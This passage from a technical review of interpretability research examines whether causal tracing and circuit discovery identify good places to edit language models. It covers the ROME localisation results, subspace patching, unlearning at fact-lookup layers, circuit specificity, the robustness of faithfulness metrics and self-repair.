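where *p* is the probability of the new, false object. A score of 1 means that the edited model is certain of the new answer. They scaled the tracing effect in a similar way, as the fraction of the lost probability that restoring a layer brings back.

At layer 6, which ROME edits by default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then fitted regressions to see how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explained (R²). The choice of layer explained 94.7%, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and both together 94.8%.

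Most of the 94.7% figure probably reflects failure at the last layer, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every other layer tested. That left little other variation for tracing to explain. But the result also holds for measures that vary more. For success on paraphrased prompts, the layer explained only 27.9% of the variation in ROME's scores, and tracing added 2.4 percentage points.

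Another possible explanation is that tracing and editing are different tasks. Tracing recovers a true fact from a damaged input, whereas ROME inserts a false one into an intact input. Hase and colleagues call the usual task Error Injection, and they designed four variants of it, some of them closer to tracing:

- **Tracing Reversal** makes the model give the answer it gave when noise hid the subject.
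- **Fact Erasure** lowers the probability of the true object.
- **Fact Amplification** raises the probability of the true object.
- **Fact Forcing** raises the probability of the true object while the noise is still on the subject. It has the same input and the same goal as tracing, though it has little practical use.

They ran each variant with ROME, with MEMIT over five layers, and with constrained fine-tuning of one layer or five. The first number in each table cell is the percentage of variation in the rewrite score that the choice of layer explains. The second is the percentage that layer and tracing effect explain together.

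| Editing problem | Fine-tuning, 1 layer | Fine-tuning, 5 layers | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | 75.6 → 75.8 | 77.5 → 77.7 | 94.7 → 94.8 | 67.7 → 67.8 |
| Tracing Reversal | 6.7 → 6.7 | 75.1 → 75.2 | 29.4 → 31.0 | 21.2 → 21.8 |
| Fact Erasure | 64.3 → 64.6 | 69.8 → 70.0 | 85.7 → 85.8 | 92.5 → 92.5 |
| Fact Amplification | 38.3 → 39.3 | 42.4 → 43.6 | 88.0 → 88.0 | 90.5 → 90.6 |
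| Fact Forcing | 69.7 → 72.4 | 63.4 → 66.6 | 42.2 → 42.5 | 34.5 → 35.4 |

Tracing added at most 3.2 points, in Fact Forcing with fine-tuning. The relationship there was positive and statistically significant (*p* < 0.0001) but too weak to be useful. Even in that case, always editing an early-to-middle MLP layer would work better than using the traces to choose a layer. In Fact Erasure, the variant closest to removing knowledge, tracing added at most 0.3 points.

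Each fact might also be spread across so many layers that an edit to any layer changes part of it. To test this, Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, and the results barely changed. They also got similar results with GPT-2 XL, with the zsRE dataset, and with a localisation method that zeroes MLP outputs instead of restoring them.

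The best layer to edit also depends on the measure. In one test, the original model wrote descriptions of each subject, and the measure was how much less probable the edit made them. Later layers were generally better to edit by this measure, which is mostly the opposite of the results on the other measures.

These experiments cover only short English prompts, two models of at most 6 billion parameters, and edits to MLP layers. Tracing correctly pointed to the subject's last token, but it did not show which layer to edit for a given fact.

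### How an edit can override a mechanism from elsewhere

Hase and colleagues hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit to one layer could then override information that the model builds up in others. They found this plausible but puzzling, because reordering a transformer's layers badly damages the model, which suggests that it matters where information enters.

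ROME searches for its new value while every other layer runs as usual, which makes the hypothesis more plausible. If later layers still add "Seattle" to the residual stream, the new value has to outweigh what they add. The edit can therefore change the output without removing the old association.

In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues studied how edits affect circuits. They used ACDC with zero ablation to find circuits for facts such as "The official language of France is French", mainly in GPT-2 medium and large. These circuits include "mover" heads, which carry information from the subject to the last token, and "relation" heads, which attend to the words that specify the question. After a ROME edit, the new information tended to enter at the edited layer, and existing mover heads in later layers carried it to the last token. Fine-tuning instead put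 the new token directly into the model, where it dominated later predictions.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a more precise account of how a layer can acquire a role it didn't have. They studied subspace patching, which replaces only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. For a direction **v** of length 1, patching from input *A* into input *B* gives

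$$
\text{act}_B^{\text{patched}} = \text{act}_B + \left(\mathbf{v}^{\top}\text{act}_A - \mathbf{v}^{\top}\text{act}_B\right)\mathbf{v}
$$

Patching along **v** can change the output as if a feature had switched from its value in *B* to its value in *A*, even if **v** is not where the model represents the feature. This can happen when **v** is the sum of two unrelated directions. The first varies with the feature but has no effect on the output. The second can affect the output but normally stays constant, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Patching along the sum uses the variation in the first direction to activate the second.

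Their toy network turns an input *x* into three hidden values (*x*, 0, *x*) and computes its output as 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The output is therefore *x*, and all of it comes through the third value. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first two values, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output from 1 to 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network now gives the output for an input of 5, even though the patch changed only the first two values, which contribute nothing to the output without the patch.

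In GPT-2 small, an MLP block's output matrix turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so its null space, the set of activation directions that have no effect on the output, has at least 2,304 dimensions. Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to look for a direction in the layer-8 MLP that carries the position signal in the IOI task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues had found no significant role for this block. The table shows how far each patch lowered the logit difference, as a percentage of its original value. A value above 100% means the model favours the wrong name on average.

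| What was patched | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Whole layer-8 MLP | −8% |
| Learned direction in that MLP | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part the Name Movers' queries ignore | 127.5% |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that provably does nothing by itself eliminates most of the direction's effect, and patching the whole MLP block slightly helps the model. The residual-stream direction passes the same tests. Makelov and colleagues also showed that the S-Inhibition heads write to it, which fits the known circuit.

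Alternatively, the MLP may contain two real signals that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues admit that they can't define a true explanation well enough to rule this out, but they think it unlikely. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they could still find a direction with an even stronger effect, so finding such a direction is weak evidence of what the MLP has learned.

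The same reasoning applies to ROME. A rank-one edit adds **ab**<sup>⊤</sup> to the output matrix *W*, which adds (**b**<sup>⊤</sup>**x**)**a** to the block's output for an activation **x**. Makelov and colleagues looked for an intervention on **x** along a single direction **v** that would have nearly the same effect, and found that the best one has the form

$$
\mathbf{v} = \alpha W^{+}\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{u}, \qquad W\mathbf{u} = 0
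$$

where *W*<sup>+</sup> is the pseudoinverse of *W* and α is a constant. The first term makes the block write in the direction **a**. The second lies in the null space and is free to vary, so it can determine which activations trigger the change. In layers 20–35 of GPT-2 XL, this intervention closely matched ROME. When they removed **u**, every rewrite score fell below 0.001.

Conversely, they derived a rank-one edit from any such patch. Their argument implies that workable edits should exist in most MLP layers between the point where a model identifies the subject and the point where it uses the answer, including layers that play no part in recalling the fact. This would explain why ROME succeeded almost everywhere that Hase and colleagues tried it. The evidence covers only the rewrite score and the overall size of the change, not facts that should change along with the edited one. An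 edit can acceptably use a dormant path, since it is supposed to change the model, but its success doesn't show that the layer held the fact.

### Whether a successful edit confirms the localisation

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the converse inference on truthfulness, which is much broader than a single fact. They started from an earlier method that makes a model more truthful by shifting the outputs of selected attention heads while it runs. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

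The earlier method chooses heads with probes, simple classifiers that predict from a head's activations whether an answer is truthful. It takes the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and shifts each head's activations by the difference between their averages on truthful and untruthful answers. Wang and Veitch compared these heads with 16 random sets of 16 heads, shifted in the same way. They scored the generated answers for truthfulness and informativeness and multiplied the two scores, so a model can't do well just by refusing to answer. Shifting the selected heads gave much better results than shifting the random ones (*p* = 1.6 × 10<sup>−8</sup>), and many random sets had no noticeable effect.

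The matched random control may have measured how well this method suits each head rather than how much each head could contribute, so the evidence for the localisation may be weaker than it looks. The probes and the shifts both depend on the same activations. If a probe can't separate truthful from untruthful answers at some head, the average difference there will also be noisy, and the shift will work badly.

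To remove this confound, Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads. They adapted LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes a weight matrix and trains a low-rank matrix added to it. Their version adds the following to the residual stream at each layer:

$$
\langle \mathbf{a}, \mathbf{o} \rangle \sum_{h \in S} W_h \mathbf{b}_h
$$

Here **o** contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, *W<sub>h</sub>* is the matrix through which head *h* writes to the stream, and *S* is the chosen set of heads. They trained the vectors **b**<sub>h</sub>, which set the direction of the shift at each head, and **a**, which sets its strength for each input, to raise the probability of truthful answers relative to untruthful ones. For comparison, they trained the output matrices of all the heads with the same objective.

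With optimised edits, the 16 selected heads did about as well as training all the heads, but the same random sets as before often did just as well. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five matched full training, and none of those five had high probe accuracy.

"One head" is a slight overstatement, because the method as described restricts only where the edit writes, and the edit's strength can depend on every head in the same layer. The selected heads also kept a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, which measure the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers, so they might be special in some other way. Even so, if several unrelated heads can each produce nearly the best achievable change, success at one of them can't show that truthfulness is located there.

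Whether a successful edit proves localisation depends on how localisation is defined. In the weakest sense, a behaviour is localised to a place if an edit there can change it, which any successful edit proves. In the strongest sense, the place must be unique or at least necessary, and a developer would need this to monitor a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads. Wang and Veitch allow that there may be useful senses in between, but see none that would apply to a place where edits work no better than at a random one.

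A circuit could even be a worse place to edit than the rest of the model. In *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing*, Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024) trained masks over GPT-2's individual parameters to find subsets that could still perform a classification task. These subsets are circuits in a looser sense than sets of attention heads and the connections between them. Ge and colleagues then fine-tuned each circuit to accept false statements such as "A British Shorthair is a kind of dog", using 198 facts, and did the same to all the parameters outside it.

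After editing, circuits with half the model's parameters assigned lower probability to the new answers than the other half did. Random halves did not differ from their complements, so splitting the model did not by itself cause the difference. The same pattern appeared for a circuit that Ge and colleagues had extracted from a grammar task. Fine-tuning the full model worked best.

This is limited evidence about repair, because Ge and colleagues held all parameters outside the trained subset at zero, while an actual repair would leave them in place. The circuits also assigned higher probability to the true answers before editing, so editing may have had to change their predictions more. Ge and colleagues report that smaller circuits, down to 5% of the parameters, were even harder to edit, but smaller circuits also have fewer parameters to train. The comparison of equal halves avoids this difference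 in size, and it suggests that parameters important for existing knowledge aren't automatically the easiest to overwrite.

### Locating the lookup instead of the output

The strongest reply to these results is that researchers had been locating the wrong components. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of localisation. The first, output tracing, includes causal tracing and attribution patching, and scores components by how much they affect the model's final answer. Guo and colleagues used the second, which identifies the components that perform fact lookup, the step that adds a subject's properties to the residual stream before later components extract the answer.

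Output tracing may be biased towards the components that extract facts, because many facts pass through the same few components on their way to the output. Editing those components can stop the model from giving an answer in one format but leave the knowledge available in another. Removing a fact where the model looks it up should block every later route that depends on it.

Guo and colleagues tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. Their first dataset matched 1,567 athletes to basketball, baseball or football. In one task, they changed the sport of 16 or 64 athletes to one of the other two. In others, they reassigned all the athletes in one sport to golf, or removed the link between those athletes and their sport. They also edited 16 or 64 facts from CounterFact, in one case in four successive batches of 16.

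Guo and colleagues found the lookup components by manual analysis, guided by earlier work on how models recall facts. For athletes, they trained probes to read the sport from the residual stream after each layer and chose the MLP layers where accuracy rose quickly, which were layers 2–7 in Gemma-7B and 2–8 in the other two models. CounterFact has too many possible answers for probing, so they used path patching twice, first to find the components that act directly on the output and then to find the MLP blocks that act through those components. They took these MLP blocks to be the lookup components.

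They then fine-tuned only the chosen components, with loss terms for making the edit, keeping other facts and preserving ordinary text prediction. The comparisons included components chosen by causal tracing and by attribution patching, random components, random MLP blocks, all MLP blocks and the whole model. The lookup, output-tracing and random sets had equal numbers of parameters.

All the methods did about equally well on prompts in the training format, so an ordinary efficacy test would not have shown any difference. Guo and colleagues asked the same questions in multiple-choice form. When they changed individual athletes' sports, models edited at lookup chose the new answer more than 40 percentage points more often than models edited with causal tracing or without localisation. On CounterFact, lookup edits also did best on multiple-choice questions. They did best on paraphrases too,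 except when edits were made in batches, where editing random components did better.

The next table shows accuracy, in percent, after fine-tuning the models to forget which athletes play basketball. MMLU is a broad test of academic knowledge, used here to check for general damage.

| Components trained | Basketball players | Other athletes | Basketball players, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
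| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 100.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 99.8 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Fact lookup | 0.2 | 99.5 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Random | 95.2 | 98.0 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| All MLP blocks | 0.0 | 99.4 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 98.5 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

The model edited with attribution patching no longer named basketball when asked to complete a sentence, but it still picked basketball for most of the same athletes from a list of four sports. Lookup editing nearly eliminated both responses. Training the whole model, with no localisation, came much closer to lookup editing and brought multiple-choice accuracy below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. Compared with training the whole model, attribution patching worsened the result in this task more than lookup editing improved it.

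The random row is hard to interpret because training random components hardly changed the model's original answers. Guo and colleagues tuned learning rates separately only for lookup, causal tracing and the whole model, and they reused the causal tracing settings for random components. Given Wang and Veitch's result, a random control is informative only if its edit is optimised about as well as the edit it is compared with.

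The relearning results are weaker. Guo and colleagues retrained edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes, then tested them on the other half. Models edited with causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the forgotten answers, while models edited at lookup recovered about 20%. But in the appendix, training the whole model, all MLP blocks, random components or random MLP blocks gave results competitive with editing at lookup. The CounterFact version of the test was uninformative because no edited model recovered more than 7% of the forgotten answers.

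Probes showed more directly what remained inside the models. After edits guided by output tracing, a probe could still read almost every edited athlete's original sport from the early layers, as expected if the edits had overridden the fact in later layers. After lookup edits, the original sport was much less visible and the new one appeared earlier. The test is partly circular because Guo and colleagues had chosen the lookup layers by where similar probes became accurate. In Gemma-2-9B, training the whole model or all MLP blocks did about as well as the lookup edits.

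Hase and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both find that output tracing is a poor guide to where to edit. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, edits guided by it often worked no better than training the whole model, and sometimes worse. However, the layers Guo and colleagues chose for facts about athletes are close to the early-to-middle layers that Hase and colleagues recommend for every fact. Knowing which layers generally look up facts can therefore still help an editor, even if tracing a particular fact doesn't.

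The two groups also measured success differently. Hase and colleagues mostly tested whether a model gives a new answer, and an override in many different places can produce one. Guo and colleagues also tested whether the old answer was gone, which an override doesn't guarantee. Location probably matters more for removing knowledge than for adding it, and the multiple-choice results are the best evidence for this so far.

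Lookup localisation is also much harder to automate than output tracing. Guo and colleagues could look for a lookup stage because earlier researchers had divided factual recall into stages, but nobody has done this for most behaviours. The automatic methods available for those behaviours, including ACDC and edge attribution patching, score components by their effect on the output.

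## Checking that a circuit is fit to edit

Automatic discovery methods rank components for any task they are given, so they return a circuit even when it is a poor target for an edit. Most published circuits come with a faithfulness score, which shows that the selected components can reproduce the behaviour. An edit can still go wrong if the model uses different components on some inputs, if other tasks depend on the same components, or if the rest of the model compensates for the change. The score doesn't rule out these problems, but researchers can test for each of them before changing any weights.

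### Consistency, necessity and specificity

Li and Subramani measured how consistent and specific circuits are, using six tasks and five models. The tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object in the prompt, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, plus Qwen3 4B. They found circuits with two attribution methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). Like EAP-IG, RelP multiplies a change in activation by a gradient, but it computes the gradient with modified rules meant to give a better estimate of real patching.

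They first found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples, made up of the 10% of components with the highest scores. The task's circuit then contained every component that appeared in at least half of the example circuits. They also tried other thresholds, but the results below use these settings.

Their measure of consistency is reuse, the average fraction of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. If *C<sub>i</sub>* is the circuit for example *i*, *S* is the task's circuit and *n* is the number of examples,

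$$
\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}
$$

Necessity compares ablating the circuit with ablating *R*, a matched random control drawn from the rest of the model. Accuracy is measured on 200 new examples:

$$
\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without } R - \text{accuracy without } S}{\text{accuracy of the full model}}
$$

The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average it loses when the circuits of the other five tasks are ablated. Suppose a model scores 90% on addition. Its accuracy falls to 30% without the addition circuit, to 75% without a random set, and to an average of 35% without another task's circuit. Necessity is then high, at (75 − 30)/90 = 0.5, but the specificity gap is only 60 − 55 = 5 percentage points, so most of the damage isn't particular to addition.

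Li and Subramani calculated these measures for circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, which they call component-level circuits, and for circuits made of individual MLP neurons. The table gives reuse as the median over models and tasks, and the other two columns are means.

| Circuit made of | Method | Reuse | Necessity | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
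| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

Component-level circuits are consistent but hardly specific, while the reverse is true of neuron-level circuits. Li and Subramani used zero ablation, but mean ablation gave similar results, with the gap rising to only 1.6 points for component-level EAP-IG circuits and to 36.1 for neuron-level ones.

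Some results differ from the averages. Component-level circuits for Boolean logic had high reuse but low necessity, so components can recur across examples without mattering much to accuracy. Ablating the neuron-level circuit for IOI did not change IOI accuracy. The 5.4-point average gap for RelP comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was over 13 points. In the other three models it was between −1.0 and 1.1.

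The component-level results also depend on how large these circuits are. MLP blocks make up about 4% of the components in Llama 3.2 3B, but EAP-IG ranks them so highly that the average example circuit for addition includes all 28. The average in Gemma 2 2B is almost 24 of 26. Zeroing nearly every MLP block would damage performance on any task, so low specificity is unsurprising. The random control also cannot match the number of MLP blocks in these circuits, because too few remain outside them. Some of the measured necessity may therefore reflect the general importance of MLP blocks.

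Another experiment partly avoids this problem. Li and Subramani took pairs of tasks and separately ablated the components shared by both circuits and those exclusive to one. They used stricter circuits, containing only components that appeared in every example. Ablating the components exclusive to one task's circuit still usually damaged other tasks about as much as that task. The exception was addition, where ablating the exclusive components removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. A component-level circuit can therefore be specific to its task, but an editor has to test whether it is.

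### What an editor can do with each pattern

A consistent circuit that isn't specific gives an editor a reliable list of components, but changing them wholesale is likely to harm other tasks. The editor needs to change something smaller, such as one direction in a component's output, or train the components with a penalty for changing other behaviour. Ablation is also much cruder than most edits, so a low specificity gap shows that many tasks need a component, but not that every change to its weights would affect them all. Li and Subramani say that their results apply less directly to interventions on directions in activation space than to those on whole components.

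At the neuron level, the neurons that recur across a task's examples matter much more to that task than to others, so editing them should do less harm to other tasks. But they make up only a few percent of the neurons that the method selects for a typical example. Editing only these neurons could miss whatever distinguishes one input from another, which is often what the editor wants to change.

SAE features didn't resolve this trade-off in Gemma 2 2B, the only model on which Li and Subramani tested them. An SAE feature is a direction in activation space found by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild activations from a small number of active features. Mean reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and most of the difference came from addition. The specificity gap was 28.3% of baseline accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons, while component-level circuits had no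 gap. Feature circuits averaged 226 features and neuron circuits averaged 2,242 neurons, so feature circuits might be easier to inspect.

A set of features that recurs across examples can leave out the ones that determine the answer. On IOI, ablating the 256 features shared by at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own highest-scoring features cut the probability of the right name by a factor of *e*<sup>12</sup> or more. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between examples. Editing only the shared features would therefore leave the choice of name intact.

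They also suggest that low specificity may come from the model itself rather than from a failure to find the right circuit. Training may favour general-purpose operations, and reusing them across tasks might help models generalise to new ones. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks share 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. One of the three shared heads mostly attends to the beginning-of-text token, and the other two attend to whatever is relevant to the current task. Shared components like these would be poor targets for an edit meant to forbid one behaviour, but could be good ones for repairing an error that affects several.

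However, overlap alone doesn't show that two tasks use the same algorithm. Earlier researchers drew that conclusion because IOI shares many heads with a task about coloured objects, but Li and Subramani found substantial overlap even between addition and science questions. They studied only models with up to 4 billion parameters and tasks with short answers that don't require several steps, so larger models might show less overlap between tasks.

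### Disagreement between discovery methods

EAP-IG and RelP mostly find different circuits, although the table above lists them as two ways to find the same thing. Li and Subramani compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Component-level circuits from EAP-IG and RelP for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the list of components more than the choice of task did.

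The two methods may produce different lists partly because they measure different things. Li and Subramani computed RelP's gradients on the corrupted input, which estimates the effect of restoring a component, while EAP-IG averages gradients between the corrupted and clean inputs. RelP also gives less weight to MLP blocks. Neither list is necessarily wrong, but an editor would change very different weights depending on which one they followed.

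Seth and colleagues compared six methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, for which researchers had already published a detailed circuit. They took each method's top 15 components and counted how many of 15 heads from the published circuit were among them. They also measured faithfulness, both by replacing activity outside the circuit with activity from a corrupted input and by setting components outside the circuit to zero.

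| Method | Faithfulness, rest patched | Faithfulness, rest zeroed | Published heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 of 15 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 of 15 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 of 15 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 of 15 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 of 15 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 of 15 |

EAP-GP is a variant of EAP-IG that follows a different path between the two inputs. IBCircuit learns a mask over components. CD-T splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and tracks both through the model. CD-T's circuit was faithful by both measures, but its top 15 components were 12 MLP blocks and 3 heads, none of them from the published circuit.

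CD-T may have found a real part of the mechanism, because the IOI task also needs MLP blocks, which the published circuit omits. Counting only heads misses this contribution. But CD-T's list would be a bad guide for changing which name the Name Movers attend to, because it includes neither those heads nor the S-Inhibition heads that direct them. An editor can't use faithfulness to decide which of two very different selections to change.

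The comparison used one random seed and put ACDC at a disadvantage. ACDC chooses how many connections to keep, but Seth and colleagues had to convert its result into a fixed number of components. They attribute ACDC's low scores to this conversion rather than to its search.

Rerunning one method on new samples is a weaker check than running a second method, because a method can give stable results even when another would find a different circuit. When Seth and colleagues repeated EAP-IG with three seeds on two tasks in six models, the circuits overlapped by 0.80 to 0.92.

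### What a faithfulness score leaves open

EAP-GP's scores of 1.00 and 0.22 are for the same circuit, so the choice of ablation can decide whether a circuit looks faithful. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that researchers make when they test a circuit:

- how finely they divide the model;
- whether they ablate components, connections or whole paths;
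- what they replace an activation with;
- whether they treat token positions separately;
- whether they remove information from a clean run or restore it to a corrupted one;
- whether they intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

They reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

The published IOI circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference when every head outside it is mean-ablated at the relevant token positions. Miller and colleagues changed one part of this ablation method at a time and found that the score could rise above 100% or fall below 0%. Ablating connections instead of heads raised the score substantially. Ignoring token positions lowered it, and so did replacing activations with those from another sentence instead of the mean. Ablating connections at specific positions matches the original claim about the circuit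 most closely, but it gave a median score well over 100%.

A circuit's score depends even on the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then calculated a percentage. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives a much higher score. The circuit also did better on sentences that introduce the repeated name first than on those that introduce it second.

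Averages also hide large differences between prompts. Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, where the circuit's logit difference was far larger than the full model's. These scores were so extreme partly because they involved dividing by a small number, but even the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. An average near 100% can come from scores that are too high on some prompts and too low on others, so a circuit with a good average may not explain the prompts an editor wants to fix.

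No ablation is correct for every purpose, because the ablation partly defines the task. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a program that calculates what proportion of the tokens so far are the letter "x". One connection in the model carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Zeroing this connection removes information the program needs, so the connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation. Replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing, so under that kind of ablation it doesn't belong. Three discovery methods had seemed to make errors on this model and a similar one, but all three recovered the circuits perfectly once researchers used the same kind of ablation to find the circuit and to define the correct one.

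For IOI, zero ablation tests both the mechanism that makes the model produce a name and the mechanism that selects which name. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves the first mechanism and tests the second. It therefore suits an edit meant to correct the choice of name, but an edit meant to stop the model from producing names at all needs a test that includes the first mechanism.

### How self-repair hides a component's role

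Ablation can also understate what a component does, because later components may change their output to compensate for its loss, as the Backup Name Movers in the IOI circuit do. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer during factual recall, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might be expected to teach it to compensate.

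Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual attention heads on ordinary text. They started from a head's direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token, without any influence through later components. They then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculated

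$$
\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}
$$

Self-repair is Δlogit − ΔDE, where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing that contribution lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. An editor who looked only at the ablation result would underestimate the head's direct contribution by more than half.

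Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, across several model families and sizes. The self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it was so strong that the model did better without the head. Because of this variation, an editor can't correct an ablation score by multiplying it by a fixed factor.

Some self-repair doesn't involve any backup component. Before a transformer converts the residual stream into logits, a step called LayerNorm divides it by a scale *S* that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the new scale *S′* is smaller and everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the logits. If nothing else changes, the result is

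$$
\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}
$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5, and *S*/*S′* is 1.02. Removing the head leaves 9.5, and rescaling raises this to 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component's output has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they consider the figure rough.

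Repair can also come from MLP neurons that normally cancel part of an earlier component's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of the repair, but that these neurons differ between prompts. Adding a fixed set of neurons to the circuit therefore usually won't prevent this kind of repair.

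Rushing and Nanda report that the Backup Name Movers also copy names in ordinary text, so they seem to do more than replace the Name Movers. When Rushing and Nanda gave these heads the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read, the heads started copying names in the IOI task too. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal that a name is needed, and that the Name Movers normally remove the signal after acting on it.

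If this is right, restricting the behaviour at the Name Movers would leave the signal for the backups to act on, so changing an earlier step could work better. The patching experiment on the S-Inhibition heads, which reversed the model's preference, is consistent with this. Rushing and Nanda also noticed that some earlier heads, such as induction heads, don't seem to be repaired, but they didn't test this systematically.

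Self-repair is less of a problem for finding a circuit than for editing one. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out even if ablation underestimates their effects. Borderline components are easier to misclassify. An editor who wants to remove a behaviour needs to find every component that could restore it, including those that do nothing until the main ones are gone. A circuit that seems unnecessary when ablated may be unimportant, or the model may have a backup for it.

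To tell these apart, an editor can compare each component's direct effect with the result of ablating it, and look for later components whose output changes after the ablation. Ablating the main components together with the suspected backups then shows how much the backups were compensating. Rushing and Nanda also recommend holding LayerNorm's scale fixed, using path patching, or avoiding zero ablation, since ablation can put the model in states that no real input would produce.

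### Several circuits for one task

All these tests assume that the model does the task in only one way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed that a faithful circuit can hide several mechanisms. They used EAP-IG to find separate circuits in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for addition and for entity binding, which requires remembering which object is in which box. Each circuit contained the top 5% of the model's connections. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on entity binding but 0.12 on addition.

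They then found one circuit from an equal mixture of the two tasks. Its faithfulness score was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as the separate circuits' scores. Of its connections, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The discovery method had combined two mechanisms, and a reader could not have told this from the faithfulness scores.

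The poor transfer between tasks is compatible with the overlap that Li and Subramani found. Two tasks can depend on the same MLP blocks while each also depends on other connections in its own circuit. Ablating the shared blocks would then damage performance on both tasks, even though neither circuit could do the other's task alone.

A single task can also involve several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing features such as the number of people in an IOI sentence or the position of the object the model has to recall. In three models, they found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, meaning that each circuit explained the other variant about as well as that variant's own circuit did. Another 86 transferred in only one direction and 7 in neither. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for recalling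 the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that variant but only 0.27 when the model had to recall the eighth.

One-way transfer might mean that one mechanism includes the other, so the seven pairs that failed in both directions, four of them IOI pairs, are the clearest evidence of separate mechanisms. Comparing lists of connections would have been a poor substitute for testing transfer, because the median overlap was nearly the same for pairs that transferred both ways (0.54) and pairs that transferred one way (0.55).

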